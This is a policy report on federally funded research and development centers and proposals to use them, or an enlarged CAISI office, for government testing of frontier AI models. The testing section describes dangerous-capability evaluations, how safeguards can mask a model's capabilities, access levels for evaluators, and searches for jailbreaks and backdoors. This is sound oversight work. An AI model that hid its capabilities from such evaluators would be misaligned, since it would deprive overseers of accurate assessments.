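# Federally funded research and development centers as a model for public AI safety research

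## What a federally funded research and development center is

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a US federal agency funds and a contractor runs. The agency is called the sponsor, and the contractor, usually a university or a nonprofit company, is called the operator. The researchers work for the operator and are not civil servants. FFRDCs include Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a small group of policy analysts.

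The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's procurement rules, reserves federally funded research and development centers for a "special long-term research or development need" that neither an agency's own staff nor its ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. A center accepts limits on its business that most companies would refuse. In exchange, it may see sensitive government files, private suppliers' proprietary data, and other information that ordinary contractors do not, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report. Policy writers have proposed the same exchange for artificial intelligence, with a center that would test advanced AI models for the government or even build them.

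### Origins

Before the Second World War, the federal government paid for little scientific research outside agriculture. The war changed that within a few years, and the oldest centers date from it. Los Alamos and the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee both began as parts of the atomic bomb project. Civil service rules on pay and recruitment made it hard for the government to attract and keep scientists, while a contractor could hire on its own terms. Gallo reports this as a widely held belief, then and now, but does not measure how much talent the government lost because of the rules.

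MITRE, a nonprofit engineering company that operates several centers, describes a second motive in *FFRDCs—A Primer*. During the Cold War, officials wanted steady technical advice on what to buy, and a firm that hopes to sell the government a radar is a poor judge of which radar it needs. The centers were therefore meant to advise on systems they neither made nor sold. MITRE has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but its description of the hiring problem agrees with Gallo's, and current rules bar centers from competing with private firms for most federal work.

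Sources disagree on when Lincoln Laboratory, the defense research laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was founded. Gallo places it among the centers founded during the war, while MITRE dates it to 1951 and traces it to MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory. That origin would explain the discrepancy, since the Radiation Laboratory did the wartime radar work.

For two decades the agencies called these bodies Federal Contract Research Centers. The present name dates from November 1967, when the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated science policy across the government, sent the agencies a memorandum with criteria for setting one up. A center had to:

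- carry out research or development, or manage it;
- be a separate corporation or a distinct unit within a parent organization;
- work under the direction of the federal government;
- draw at least 70% of its funding from the federal government, typically from one agency;
- have a long-term relationship with that agency, of about five years or more;
- use facilities that the government, for the most part, owned or paid for;
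- have an average budget of at least $500,000 a year.

These criteria, as Gallo lists them, cover money, structure and duration, but not the objectivity of a center's advice. In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets purchasing policy for the whole government, revised the arrangements in a policy letter. In 1990 it wrote the letter's principles into the procurement rules as FAR section 35.017, which now governs the centers' creation, use, review and closure. The section requires centers to be objective, independent and free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning ties that could bias their advice or give them an unfair advantage.

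The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969, according to MITRE. Industry and the civil service gradually acquired skills that only the centers had once offered, and some centers gave up the designation so they could compete for contracts.

### Types and scale

In February 2026 there were 41 centers, sponsored or co-sponsored by 12 agencies. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 and the Department of Defense 10. The National Science Foundation keeps the official list but does not decide which centers belong on it. It adds a center when the head of an agency notifies it in writing that they have approved one.

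The list uses a classification that the Defense Department devised. Twenty-six of the centers are research and development laboratories, which develop and prototype new technology. One is the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research, which Leidos Biomedical Research runs for the Department of Health and Human Services. Frederick is unusual because Leidos is a for-profit company. The procurement rules allow for-profit operators, but nonprofits run most centers, and the Defense Department allows only nonprofits to run its own.

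Another ten are study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy. The Center for Naval Analyses, which grew out of the Navy's wartime Operations Research Group, is one. The remaining five are systems engineering and integration centers. They help an agency specify a complex system, choose among designs and check that the finished system works, while other companies build it. The Aerospace Corporation runs one for the Defense Department. The official definition of this type includes testing and verifying performance, which is the closest the classification comes to the work of an AI evaluator.

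In fiscal year (FY) 2024 the centers carried out over $31 billion of federally funded research and development, 17% of the national total. Their share was 5% in FY1953 and 12% in FY1988, so it has grown while the number of centers has fallen. The work has also become more applied, with basic research falling from 38% of the centers' federally funded work in FY2007 to 21% in FY2024.

Centers vary so much in size that an average would be misleading. Sandia National Laboratories, another nuclear weapons laboratory, spent $4.6 billion of federal research money in FY2024. The center that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on radioactive waste spent $4.4 million, about a thousandth of that. A proposal for "an FFRDC for AI" therefore gives little indication of the center's size unless it includes a budget.

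### Operators and centers

People often call RAND and MITRE FFRDCs. They are operators. RAND is a nonprofit policy research organization that runs four centers, and MITRE runs six. The confusion is old, and MITRE itself contributes to it by describing RAND as "the first FFRDC." The center in question is Project Air Force, which RAND has operated since 1946 by Gallo's dating and which is one part of RAND's business. (Los Alamos, in any case, is older.) Gallo's list gives the following centers for the two organizations, with the federally funded research and development that each carried out in FY2024:

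| Operator | Center | Sponsor | FY2024, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Arroyo Center | Defense | 37.7 |
| RAND | National Defense Research Institute | Defense | 71.5 |
| RAND | Project Air Force | Defense | 47.8 |
| RAND | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | 77.6 |
| MITRE | National Security Engineering Center | Defense | 1,431.7 |
| MITRE | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | 250.3 |
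| MITRE | Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Social Security Administration | 281.2 |
| MITRE | CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services | 248.8 |
| MITRE | Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation | 163.8 |
| MITRE | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | National Institute of Standards and Technology | 23.6 |

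Both organizations also do work outside these centers. The procurement rules permit this because the ban on competing with private firms applies only to the center, not to its parent organization. RAND's name on an AI paper therefore does not show whether the paper was the work of an FFRDC or whether a center's duties applied to it.

### Government-owned laboratories

At Los Alamos, the Energy Department owns the site and equipment, and a contractor employs the staff and manages the laboratory. This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. The contractor is Triad National Security, a partnership of the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Triad won the contract in 2018, after the Energy Department became dissatisfied with the previous operator, partly over health and safety. The University of California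 had also been part of the earlier management, and reporters asked at the time how much would change.

Public ownership allowed the department to replace the manager and keep the laboratory. The department also has a field office at each of its centers, where federal employees supervise daily operations.

Project Air Force is a unit within RAND, and the Air Force mainly buys analysts' time from it. Unlike Los Alamos, the kind of FFRDC many people picture, it has no government laboratory to hand over. Even the 1967 criteria allowed this, since they accepted facilities that the government paid for as well as those it owned.

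The 15 university affiliated research centers have a long-term tie to a sponsor, as FFRDCs do, but their sponsor is always part of the Defense Department. Each must also belong to a university and include education in its mission. They are freer than FFRDCs to compete for public and private contracts. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University gave up FFRDC status to become one of these centers.

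### Testing frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their developers are the companies that train them. To test a model for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator chooses something the model might do or help a person do, such as breaking into a computer network or working with a pathogen, and writes tasks that require that ability. The evaluator runs the model on the tasks many times, because its answers vary, and scores the results. Some studies instead measure "uplift," which is how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft guide to such studies open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

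An evaluator's findings depend heavily on which version of the model the developer provides. The public version has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and often a cap on the number of queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that this version is a poor basis for a test because safeguards can hide the model's full capabilities, and a cap may leave too few runs for a statistically significant result. If the model refuses to explain a step in making a toxin, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is unable to explain the step or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could try to remove the safeguards.

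The same paper distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The chain of thought can help the evaluator tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and can include fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's behavior. White-box access exposes all of the internals, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and the gradients, which show how a small change in the model would alter its output.

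For most of the strongest models, all of this sits on the developer's computers. The exceptions are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Government testers didn't need the developer's permission to run the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and its assessment appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. With a closed model, an evaluator who wants more access than a customer gets needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

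CAISI, the US government's office for this work, is part of NIST, so it is an in-house government office rather than an FFRDC. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for safety and testing, and provide test environments for researchers.

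On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute for the first time, dropping "safety" and calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI industry's main point of contact for testing and kept the evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

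The second followed in the fall of 2026. On September 29, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Reuters was using the office's current name by October 12, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This time, little changed except the vocabulary. The list of tasks on the office's page is nearly word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI."

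CAISI gets access to closed models through voluntary agreements. It announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026. Their agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Access to those versions would address the problem of hidden capabilities for as long as developers choose to provide it.

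ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also describes an informal reporting line to the White House and a halt in the publication of CAISSI's research. NIST already sponsors an FFRDC, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which is the smallest of the six FFRDCs that MITRE runs and spent more than twice CAISSI's yearly budget in FY2024.

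## How a center is created, directed and reviewed

NIST had to follow FAR section 35.017 when it set up its cybersecurity center, and an agency that wanted an AI center would follow much the same steps. It would show that it needs the center, give public notice, sign an agreement with an operator, approve the center's work, and review the arrangement at least once every five years. But the government is rewriting these rules, and two versions now exist.

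### Which rules apply

In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the federal procurement rules, began rewriting them all under an executive order meant to simplify federal purchasing. That July it posted a new version of Part 35, on research contracts, which moved the FFRDC provisions from section 35.017 to their own subpart, 35.4. The subpart appears on the government's *FAR Overhaul* page. The council offered the text to agencies as a "class deviation," a standing permission to depart from the codified rule.

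Virtually all agencies have adopted the deviations, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The old rule, section 35.017, is still codified. CustomsMobile's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*, an online copy of the federal regulations, still listed sections 35.017 to 35.017-7 on August 6, 2026. The council formally proposed the new Part 35 on September 18, with comments due by October 19, but gave no date for a final rule. Wiley's tracking page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), listed no final rule at the start of December. Some of the proposed rules also go further than the deviations. An agency that starts a center today would therefore almost certainly work from subpart 35.4, but the final wording may differ from both that subpart and section 35.017.

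Another law firm's line-by-line comparison (Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*) shows that most of the edits affecting FFRDCs only simplify the language. The few substantive edits concern public notice and work for outside clients.

### The tests for a new center

Before an agency creates a center, or changes the basic purpose of an existing one, it must establish that:

- no existing source can effectively meet the need;
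- the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work objectively;
- support for the center will be reasonably steady;
- the mission is clear enough to separate the center's work from work that other contractors should do;
- controls will keep the government's costs reasonable.

The center must also be free of organizational conflicts of interest and be either an autonomous organization or a distinct unit of its parent. It may not manufacture anything in quantity unless a statute allows it.

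The first two tests are in tension, because an agency has to show both that it cannot do the work well enough itself and that it knows enough to tell good work from bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a center at the Commerce Department and would have the department's own testing office, then called CAISI, judge the work. The funding test is also awkward, because an agency cannot promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated.

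The sponsor applies all these tests itself. It must notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy but doesn't need that office's consent. The head of the sponsoring agency gives final approval, though at Commerce a designee may give it under the department's supplement to the rules, *1335.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*. The Federation of American Scientists says the Office of Federal Procurement Policy must also review the plan. That may be the practice, but neither the codified test, *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, nor its replacement requires this.

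The public gets a chance to object to a planned center. Under the old rule, the sponsor had to publish at least three notices over 90 days, both in the Federal Register and on the government's contracting website, describing the center and asking for comments. The new text requires only one notice, on the website, at least 90 days before the sponsor issues the contract action, which reduces some paperwork but doesn't shorten the process. If a law requires the center, the sponsor can skip the notice.

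### From notice to contract

Agencies usually take 12 to 18 months to go from announcing a center to choosing its operator, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation gives the example of the Department of Homeland Security, which announced on April 3, 2008 that it would set up a systems engineering center and chose MITRE to run it in 2009. NIST took about 17 months for its cybersecurity center, publishing the first notice on April 22, 2013 and awarding MITRE the contract on September 24, 2014.

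If Commerce published a notice for an AI center on January 15, 2027, and the process took the same 17 months, it would have a contract in mid-June 2028. The 90-day notice period would end in mid-April 2027. The remaining 14 months would presumably go to choosing an operator and negotiating terms, so a sponsor that wanted to move faster would have to shorten that stage. The contract would come seven months before the next presidential inauguration, so the officials who wrote the center's mission might not be the ones who direct its work.

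The whole delay is probably longer than seventeen months, because that figure leaves out the time an agency needs to make its case and find the money before the first notice, and the time an operator needs to hire people and obtain security clearances after the award. Legislation does not necessarily shorten the process. In 2002 Congress authorized Homeland Security to set up centers, and the department created its first in April 2004. An agency could move faster by giving the work to an existing center if the work fits that center's mission. If the agency has to change the center's basic purpose to make the work fit, the creation tests and the notice apply again.

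### The sponsoring agreement

A written sponsoring agreement, which may be part of the contract or a separate document, governs the relationship. It lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more after a review. The agreement, or the agency's general policy, has to state the center's purpose, bar it from competing for other federal work, and specify whether it may accept work from nonsponsors (anyone other than the sponsor who pays a center for specific work). It must also set terms for ending the relationship, including who owns the capital assets and what happens to any reserve funds the center holds.

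One benefit for the government is that it can trust the center with sensitive data. The codified policy, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, also gives the center special access to federal employees, equipment and property. But it does not require companies to hand anything over, so a center would have no more right to a closed AI model than the Commerce Department's testing office has now.

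Easier hiring is the other large benefit, because the operator is free of many federal restrictions on pay and recruitment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. An operator may pay above the cap, but the sponsor still has to provide the money and keep the costs reasonable.

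The rules encourage long relationships between agencies and their centers, partly because stable work attracts good staff. For example, the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964, according to Gallo. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 helps make such long relationships possible by exempting agencies from open bidding when they award a contract to maintain an essential research capability at an FFRDC.

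In return, the center may not compete with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. It can answer an agency's request for information unless the sponsor forbids it. The center must also disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.

Private contractors think this exchange favors the centers. Their trade association, the Professional Services Council, has argued that companies can do systems engineering as well as the centers or better, and in 1997 a Defense Science Board task force found the lack of competition for much of the centers' work unjustified. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, another advisory body, agreed that for-profit firms could now supply most of the technical services, but it saw good reasons to use a center where a firm would have a conflict of interest or the work required access to companies' confidential information. By that reasoning,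 a center is easier to justify for work that involves rival companies' confidential information than for general policy studies.

### Tasks and outside clients

Everything a center does must fit its purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. Sponsors vary in how closely they check this. At the Defense Department, the primary sponsor must approve each piece of work before it goes on contract. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which itself operates centers, brought together experts who recommended a lighter approach, in which the sponsor sets the objectives and the laboratory chooses the projects and methods.

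A center may also work for organizations other than its sponsor if the sponsoring agreement allows it. A federal agency that wants such work must show the sponsor in writing that it has considered whether private industry could do the job, and provide any findings required by the Economy Act, which governs purchases by one agency from another. If the sponsor permits, the agency can contract with the center directly and is then responsible for following the competition rules.

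The rewrite matters more for nonsponsor work than for public notice. The old rule made the sponsor responsible for ensuring that a nonsponsor's work fit the center's mission. The new text still requires the work to fit but no longer assigns that duty to the sponsor. The old rule's examples of nonsponsors included for-profit organizations, while the new list includes nonprofits but not companies. Companies can still qualify, because the list is only illustrative and the definition of a nonsponsor still covers any organization outside the government. However, the new policy statement mentions only work for other agencies, while the old one referred to work for anyone "other than the sponsoring agency." A center that expected AI developers to pay for tests would be wise to have that written into its agreement.

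Outside work can also draw a center away from the need that justified it. To address this, the Energy Department requires an in-depth review at its Office of Science laboratories when work for others exceeds a threshold based on the laboratory's operating budget.

### Limits on the Defense Department

Congress controls the Defense Department's centers more tightly. Every year since 1993, the defense appropriations act has barred the department from creating new ones. The department would therefore need an exception from Congress to sponsor a new AI center, but it could assign AI work to one of its ten existing centers.

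Under a separate, permanent statute, 10 U.S.C. 4126, the Defense Department, the military departments, Homeland Security and NASA must report a new center's purpose and scope to Congress and wait 60 days before spending defense appropriations to operate it. The rule covers any center that did not exist before June 2, 1986. This requirement alone would only delay a new center, and the yearly ban is the main obstacle. Neither restriction applies to the Commerce Department.

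The appropriations acts also set a staff-year ceiling, which limits the technical staff time that the department may buy from its centers each year. The department divides this total among the centers, and each center's share in effect caps its defense budget. If the Air Force asked Lincoln Laboratory to evaluate AI models, the hours would come out of the same allotment as the laboratory's other defense work. Gallo cites section 8026 of Public Law 119-75 as a recent example of both the ban and the ceiling, but doesn't give the number of staff years.

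Supporters of the ceiling believe it makes the Defense Department set priorities and keeps the centers to suitable work. In 2018, defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that demand was far above the ceiling and that they had to defer work to later years. The Defense Business Board found it unclear how rigorously the department divided up the total.

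The ceiling does not apply to work that defense centers do for other agencies, so Commerce could, with the sponsor's permission, buy time from a defense center without using any of the Defense Department's allotment. Defense appropriations acts of the 2010s also exempted staff time funded from the national and military intelligence budgets.

### Renewal and closure

Before renewing an agreement, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center and whether another source could do the work. It must also assess how well the center has met its needs, including whether the center has stayed objective and independent and whether its management controls costs. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew. The rewrite barely changed the review criteria.

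The sponsor thus judges both the center and its own earlier decision to create it. The rules do not require an outside reviewer, and sponsors have sometimes skipped parts of the review. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not assessed who else could run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology operates, even though the rules required it. The inspector general concluded that NASA therefore could not know whether it was getting the best value. The Defense Business Board has recommended that independent experts review each defense center's mission, the quality of its work and the relevance of its skills every seven to ten years.

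A sponsor that no longer wants a center must tell the other agencies that use it and give them a chance to take over as sponsor. If none does, the sponsor has to phase the center out.

### The record on management

The most expensive failure in Gallo's account happened at Los Alamos. In 2004, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student, the laboratory shut down for seven months at a cost of $370 million. Two computer hard drives had gone missing there in 2000. The GAO has listed the Energy Department's contract management as a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. In 2009 it narrowed the listing to major contracts and projects in two parts of the department, one of which, the National Nuclear Security Administration, manages three of the centers. The listing was still in place in 2025.

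In other departments, auditors have found that officials know too little about how well their centers perform. The GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon office in charge of the defense centers had no yearly access to information on their performance and effectiveness. Without it, the office could not easily spot duplicated work or check whether the centers still served the department's priorities. In 2024, the GAO found that Homeland Security's process for coordinating research might miss some of its centers' projects. The department also relied on incomplete user surveys and did not fully analyze the written comments in them. Neither report showed that the centers' work was poor.

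Critics of the Energy Department make the opposite complaint, that it micromanages its laboratories. Three think tanks from across the political spectrum, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, jointly argued this in 2013. They pointed to hundreds of federal employees in site offices and a growing chain of officials approving decisions that, in their view, research teams and laboratory managers should make. They argued that this delays routine business, raises costs and destroys the flexibility that was the reason for using contractors.

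The two complaints can both be true, since a department can approve every purchase and still not know whether the research is good. Since 2002, the Energy Department has tried to move from checking individual transactions to checking the systems its contractors use to monitor themselves. The National Academy of Public Administration urged caution in 2013, because some of these systems were less mature than others and the department still had to verify that they could catch problems early.

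A sponsor can also put the contract out to bid. From FY1998 to FY2009, Congress required the Energy Department to do so for all its centers unless the Secretary granted a waiver and explained it in detail. A commission that examined the practice in 2003 found that competition "imposes discipline" and can improve performance in ways that oversight alone does not. But in 2009 the department concluded that new contractors had in most cases not outperformed the old ones, and that it could arguably have achieved the improvements it did see without competition. A competition took about 18 months of staff time, nearly a third of a five-year term, and each bidder spent an estimated $3 million to $5 million on its proposal.

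The department's conclusion deserves some weight because the department had run the competitions. But the conclusion appeared in the policy that set out the department's discretion to compete or extend each contract, and Gallo quotes no performance figures to support it. It also does not address the commission's main argument. If competition works by making operators fear losing their contracts, some of the benefit would come from operators who improved and kept them, which a comparison of new contractors with old ones would miss.

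## Proposals to use the form for AI

Testing frontier models is not the main purpose of any of the 41 existing centers. Proposals for AI centers date to at least 2019, when the computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. It recommended new laboratories, each costing about $100 million a year, with missions in fields such as health and education. Their purpose was to apply AI in those fields, not to look for dangerous capabilities.

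Testing became part of these proposals in October 2023, when the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, published *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems*. It proposed a rapid-response team within an existing FFRDC to record AI incidents and vulnerabilities, test models and recommend fixes. The Commerce Department would lead a group of sponsoring agencies.

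NAIAC's precedent was the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up in the 1980s at the Software Engineering Institute, a defense center at Carnegie Mellon University. The team had basic capabilities within several months, though the institute was itself new, which may have made it easier to add a task. The Department of Homeland Security now supports the team, while the Defense Department still sponsors the institute. A civilian agency can therefore pay for long-running work at a defense center, and start it much sooner than it could open its own center. NAIAC did not estimate the cost of its AI team.

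### The National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists has made the most detailed proposal for a new center, a National AI Laboratory for the Commerce Department. The proposal followed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. By the federation's count, nearly two fifths of that plan's recommendations involve Commerce.

The laboratory would develop ways to measure AI models, build benchmarks for international standards, and advise on export promotion and export controls. It would also look for security risks in American and foreign models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), hidden backdoors and leaks of sensitive data. Safety testing would be one part of a trade agenda, and some of the staff would help American companies sell AI abroad.

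The laboratory would experiment on models that others had trained and perhaps build small ones, but it would not train frontier models. The federation expects the computing for this work to cost millions of dollars a year. It describes two possible sizes for the laboratory. The smaller, called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as NIST's cybersecurity center. It could start sooner but could not cover everything Commerce has to do. The federation does not estimate the size or cost of the full laboratory, but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

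That comparison fits badly with the argument about pay. A budget of $130 million for 700 employees comes to about $186,000 each, which has to cover computers, offices and overhead as well as salaries. Senior industry researchers are said to earn five times the federal pay cap. If that means the cap on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which was $195,200 in 2025, they earn $976,000. At that rate the whole budget would pay 133 senior researchers and leave nothing for computing. The operator would be free to match industry pay, but it could do so for only a small part of its staff.

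The Federation of American Scientists also goes through the tests that the procurement rules set for a new center:

| Test | The federation's answer |
|---|---|
| No existing source can effectively meet the need | Other centers' AI work serves defense, cybersecurity or science; work in industry and universities is not comprehensive |
| The government can judge the center's work | Commerce's testing office, then called CAISI, would do it |
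| Support will be reasonably steady | This may depend on continuing support from Congress's appropriations committees |
| The operator is autonomous, or a distinct unit, and free of conflicts | Commerce and NIST would choose among nonprofits and universities, including nonprofits devoted to AI measurement |
| The mission is clearly separate from other contractors' work | No separate answer, though Commerce should mark off the new center's scope from that of the cybersecurity center |
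| Controls keep costs reasonable | No answer |

The answer about government expertise has since weakened. The testing office hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The head of NIST is now also its acting director. Reuters, citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House. An office in that condition would struggle to supervise a center with 700 staff, and might need some of the experts the center would be trying to hire.

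### Do existing centers already meet the need?

The federation's case for a new center depends on showing that the existing ones are inadequate. It acknowledges that the Software Engineering Institute has deep expertise in AI, but notes that the institute's mission is to bring new capabilities to the Defense Department. MITRE's center at NIST works on cybersecurity, and Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly use AI to speed up science.

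This shows that nobody is now doing the whole job for Commerce. The legal test is harder to pass, because it depends on whether an existing source *could* do the job effectively. NAIAC thought in 2023 that several existing centers had both the capability and the mission for its rapid-response team. In October 2026 the federation itself proposed that the Software Engineering Institute and three other defense centers assess frontier models. Similarly, if one of the nonprofits devoted to AI measurement is good enough to run the laboratory, Commerce would have to explain why it could not hire that nonprofit under an ordinary contract.

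The best argument for a new center is probably the breadth of the work. An existing defense center could take on cyber testing without much change, but advising on export controls and negotiating technical standards with allies are far from its mission. The argument is therefore stronger for the full laboratory than for the smaller testbed, even though the testbed is easier to fund.

### Would researchers accept less pay for the freedom to publish?

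The federation expects the laboratory to pay less than the best industry offers but still attract some researchers, because they could choose important problems and publish the results. It says many leading industry researchers have sought university posts despite drastically lower salaries, but gives no figures for how many have moved or how large a pay cut they took.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that these people are increasingly concentrated in the private sector.

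A bigger difficulty is that the promise of freedom to publish may be hard to keep. Developers lend closed models under confidentiality terms, and some security tests are classified, so the work that most needs a center's special access is also the hardest to publish. The government's testing office has stopped releasing its reports, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. Nothing in the procurement rules would stop a center's sponsor from making the same decision. Commerce could include a right to publish in the sponsoring agreement, with exceptions for classified and proprietary material. Without that right, the center could not guarantee recruits the freedom to publish. Research on open-weight models would be easier to publish, but researchers can also do that work at a university.

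### Defense centers as outside assessors

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

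Participation is voluntary. Developers that take part can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps if a major developer declines or 30 days is too short. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so not all of the government's dealings with developers have been voluntary.

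The NSA director thus both helps to set the standard and decides who meets it. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and standing to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate some of its centers as third-party assessors, and names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
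- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses;
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

All four centers have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities. Liu also expects them to be neutral because they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the program in which outside assessors examine cloud services for the government. The centers could therefore expose a poor judgment by the NSA but could not overrule it. They would also not be very independent of the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four.

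The plan avoids the long wait for a new center and the need to build a laboratory. Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money but considers both manageable, because the centers already have contracts and staff. Time may be the tighter limit, since an assessor that started only after the NSA had finished would have only what remained of the 30 days.

Existing contracts also do not add staff time, and in 2018 the staff-year ceiling was already forcing the Defense Department to defer work. The room for AI assessments depends on which agency pays. Hours bought by the Treasury or by CISA, part of Homeland Security, would not count against the ceiling, and hours the NSA bought with intelligence funds might not either. If the Defense Department paid from its ordinary budget, the assessments would displace other work.

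The agencies' deadline was August 1, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the resulting framework was still not public in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The source of funding was also unclear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves open which organizations should carry out technical work such as benchmarking. The agencies could therefore use a center, but the order does not commit them to paying one.

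### Enlarging the government's own office

Commerce could also hire the testers itself. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo based on mid-2025 figures, proposes expanding the testing office into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The office would test models for catastrophic risks, research how to keep AI systems under control, and warn the president directly in an emergency.

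If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, the office would spend roughly $840,000 to $1 million a year per technical employee, about five times what the Software Engineering Institute spends per staff member. Part of the gap arises because the office's figure counts only technical staff, and computing and security presumably account for much of the rest. Some tests require the office to hold a model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model. The plan therefore includes a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips, cut off from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by foreign governments. The federation concludes that the office could not host a model's internals at an acceptable risk without this cluster. The National AI Laboratory would face the same problem if it wanted that kind of access, but its proposal includes no estimate for such a facility.

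An in-house government office could start sooner than a new laboratory because it already has testing agreements with developers and would not need a competition to choose an operator. It would still need more than 18 months to reach full capacity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' schedule. Its main weakness is pay. Special hiring authorities could shorten recruitment, and senior pay scales and retention bonuses would help a little, but the office could not offer salaries close to five times the federal cap. The federation wants both an office and a laboratory, with the office supervising the laboratory and a separate nonprofit foundation raising private money for NIST.

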